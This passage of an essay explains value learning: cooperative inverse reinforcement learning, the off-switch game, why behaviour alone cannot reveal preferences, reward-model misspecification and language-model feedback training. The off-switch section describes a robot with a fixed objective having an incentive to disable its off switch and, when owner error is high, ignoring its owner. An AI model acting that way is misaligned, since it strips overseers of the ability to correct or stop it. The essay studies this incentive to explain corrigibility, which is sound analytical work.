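The last step of the argument was to infer the reward function and pursue it. In 2016, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, raised two objections to this plan.

One objection is that if the owner wants coffee, a robot that adopts the owner's reward function will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximizing the owner's reward. Learning that the owner wants coffee then makes the robot better at helping the owner get it.

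The other objection is that standard inverse methods don't account for teaching, because they assume that a person acts as well as possible and ignores the observer. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is, and let it try.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore defined a game with two players, a human H and a robot R. At each step both take an action, and both receive the same reward:

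r(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The parameter θ represents the human's preferences, which the human knows. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible value of θ. Because they share the same rewards, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, so the designer doesn't have to add either as a separate goal.

In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

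Suppose θ is 0.52. A human acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude only that θ is above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, for a combined total of 47.84. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot can infer that the two are about equally valuable and make 50 of each, for a combined total of 51. The human gives up 0.04 at the start and gains more than 3 from the robot's better choice.

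Standard inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response to a human who acts as if alone, but this example shows that the human can sometimes do better by acting differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulated navigation task. An expert's most efficient route taught the robot little beyond where the highest reward was, whereas a deliberately instructive route also passed through a second area of high reward.

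Games with hidden information are usually extremely hard to solve. In this one, θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could turn the game into a planning problem for a single decision maker. With 100 world states and 10 possible values of θ, that problem has 1,000 hidden states. The robot needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for θ. The solution is the best the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly in advance, but a new owner and a household robot won't have done so.

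### Letting people switch the robot off

Uncertainty about the human's reward also gives the robot a reason to accept correction. In slides published by MIRI, Russell argues that a robot with a fixed objective, such as fetching coffee, has an incentive to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off. A robot that is unsure of the objective should expect a person to switch it off only when that leads to a better outcome.

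Suppose the robot estimates that a plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Carrying it out has an expected value of 2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot lets its owner choose, and the owner always decides correctly, the plan goes ahead only when it is worth 10. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot should not disable its off switch.

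If the owner chooses wrongly with probability e, the value of letting the owner decide falls to 6 − 10e. If e is above 40 percent, the robot does better by ignoring the owner. The robot also has less incentive to defer as it becomes more confident that the plan is good. If it is 95 percent sure, it defers only to an owner who errs less than 5 percent of the time.

Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that this incentive can disappear if the designer makes a mistake in the robot's prior or reward. A robot that assigns zero probability to the owner's true reward can become certain of the wrong objective, and no later behavior by the owner will correct it. The robot's uncertainty is useful in the game, but the robot still needs a sound way to infer θ from what people do.

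### Values and mistakes

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behavior alone can't provide one. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, they divided an explanation of behavior into a reward function r and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. An explanation fits if

p(r) = π

where π is the person's actual policy. The planner contains all of the person's skills, biases and lapses. Different combinations can produce the same policy, as in the case of a dieter who buys cake every Friday:

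| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Always picks the best option | Cake matters more than the diet |
| Gives in to temptation | The diet matters more than cake |
| Always picks the worst option | Cake is the least desirable thing in the shop |
| Buys cake whatever the reward | Nothing matters |

More observations don't help, because all four predict the same purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, doesn't solve the problem either. Any explanation that fits can generate the policy, so adding a short piece of code turns it into a planner that follows this policy whatever the reward, paired with a reward of zero everywhere. That empty explanation is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest one.

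The same holds for an explanation in which the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and always chooses badly. The explanation we would consider reasonable may even be more complex than these, because it also has to specify which actions were mistakes. The proof shows that we can't rely on simplicity to exclude an absurd explanation, but not that simplicity always favors one, because it allows for a fixed difference in program length.

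Paul Christiano had made a related argument in 2015, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power who knows what a person would do in every possible situation. Even this observer has no procedure for finding out what the person wants. For example, a perfect model of a chess player predicts the player's blunders too. To play better than that person, a machine has to know that the blunders were failed attempts to win, and predicting moves more accurately doesn't provide that information.

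An observer could try to list human biases and build them into the planner. *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* describes this approach and its main weakness, which is that any bias missing from the list becomes part of the inferred values. If the list leaves out procrastination, for example, the observer will conclude that people who finish their taxes at the last minute prefer to do them then.

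The same essay suggests learning the biases by watching people perform tasks with known goals. If someone is trying to win a simple game for money, an observer can identify the bad moves and learn what kinds of mistakes people make. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tested a version of this idea, using a neural network to learn a simulated agent's planner from tasks with known rewards. But with human participants, the observer is still assuming the goal, since a participant may be bored or want to finish early. People may also make different mistakes in a short game than they do when choosing a career.

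Muehlhauser and Helm looked for evidence inside the brain. Neuroscientists distinguish a deliberate system, which evaluates actions by their expected results, from a habitual one, which repeats whatever worked before. If only the deliberate system reflects what people would endorse, researchers might learn values from it and treat the influence of habit as error. This approach uses more than behavior, so it avoids the theorem as stated, but researchers must still judge that the deliberate system is the one that reflects people's values.

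Armstrong and Mindermann accepted that such assumptions make inference possible, and called them normative because observations can't establish them. Experiments by Baker and colleagues suggest that people make similar assumptions about one another all the time.

### Wrong models of human choice

In practice, researchers assume a particular planner, usually an optimal or noisily rational one. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argues that any such model will be wrong to some extent, because a complete account of how preferences lead to behavior would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. It therefore matters whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the inferred reward.

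Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in 2023 that the noisily rational model of 2007 tolerates a wide range of mistakes about the noise. As long as the person's most frequent action in every state is optimal, the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward, whatever the exact choice probabilities. A model that assumes perfect optimality is much less robust to errors.

None of the standard models is generally robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a person can rest now, which is worth 4, or exercise for a health benefit worth 10 that arrives two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.5, the benefit is worth 2.5 when the person chooses. If the noise level is 1, the person rests 82 percent of the time.

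Now suppose an observer knows that rest is worth 4 but assumes a discount factor of 0.9. To explain the same choices, the observer needs a health benefit x with 0.81x = 2.5, so x is about 3.1. More data would make the observer more confident in this wrong estimate. A machine that used it and could provide either rest or health immediately would choose rest, although the person values health two and a half times as much as rest.

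Skalse and Abate found in 2024 that even very mild errors in the assumed model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. These are worst-case results, so they don't establish how often such large errors occur with real people. Skalse also notes that the problem matters less for imitation than for finding out what someone wants.

The main reply is to aim for less than a complete and correct account of human values. In the 2015 interview, Russell accepted that a machine might never understand some "bits and pieces left in the corners", but he hoped to prove that a machine with the basics right couldn't be very harmful. Slides published by the Future of Life Institute describe an agent that has a broad prior over human preferences, avoids risks and explores cautiously. This is a sensible response to the remaining uncertainty, but caution works only if the machine is also uncertain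 about its model of how people choose. In the health example, the observer treats the discount factor as known, so it has no reason to be careful.

### Language models

Developers of language models have mostly turned to other evidence of what people want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed learning a reward function from users' feedback and then training an agent to maximize it. Usually, a person compares two answers and picks the better one. The reward model scores each answer and predicts the person's choice with the logit formula, now applied to judgments instead of actions.

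In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used about 900 comparisons of short video clips to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The Santa Fe Institute counts this as inverse reinforcement learning in its summary of a column by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. It doesn't fit the narrower sense of the term, inferring a reward from how someone acts, because nobody demonstrated a backflip.

Comparisons have practical advantages over demonstrations. People can often recognize a good answer that they couldn't have written. A comparison also includes an answer that the person rejected, which helps show what made the preferred answer good, something a demonstration leaves open. Developers still collect demonstrations, but they generally use them for behavioral cloning, as a first stage of training before the comparisons.

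Inverse reinforcement learning has a smaller role. It suits text because the dynamics are known exactly, with each new word added to the words before it. In 2024, Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind used inverse methods to learn from demonstration texts, and found that the resulting models could perform well while giving more varied answers than models trained by behavioral cloning. Jared Joselowitz and colleagues inferred reward functions from the outputs of language models trained to be less toxic. This is closer to Russell's original scientific purpose of finding the rewards that explain the behavior of animals such as bees.

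Mitchell objected that machines would have to grasp humanlike concepts before they could learn ethics through inverse reinforcement learning, and that kindness depends heavily on context. A list of features like the one Abbeel and Ng wrote for highway driving would not work for kindness. But a language model learns a lot about such concepts from ordinary text, so developers can also state what they want in English. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses a list of written principles to compare answers, and its comparisons help train the reward model.

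This changes the first step of the value-learning argument. People can write "be honest" for a system that understands English, even though they still can't write their values as a formula. A written principle can cover situations that nobody has demonstrated, and people can read it, criticize it and revise it. The model still has to interpret the principle and weigh it against others.

With comparisons, it is also still hard to separate people's values from their mistakes. If people tend to prefer a confident answer to a correct one, a reward model trained on their choices will reward confidence, and more comparisons by the same people won't correct it.
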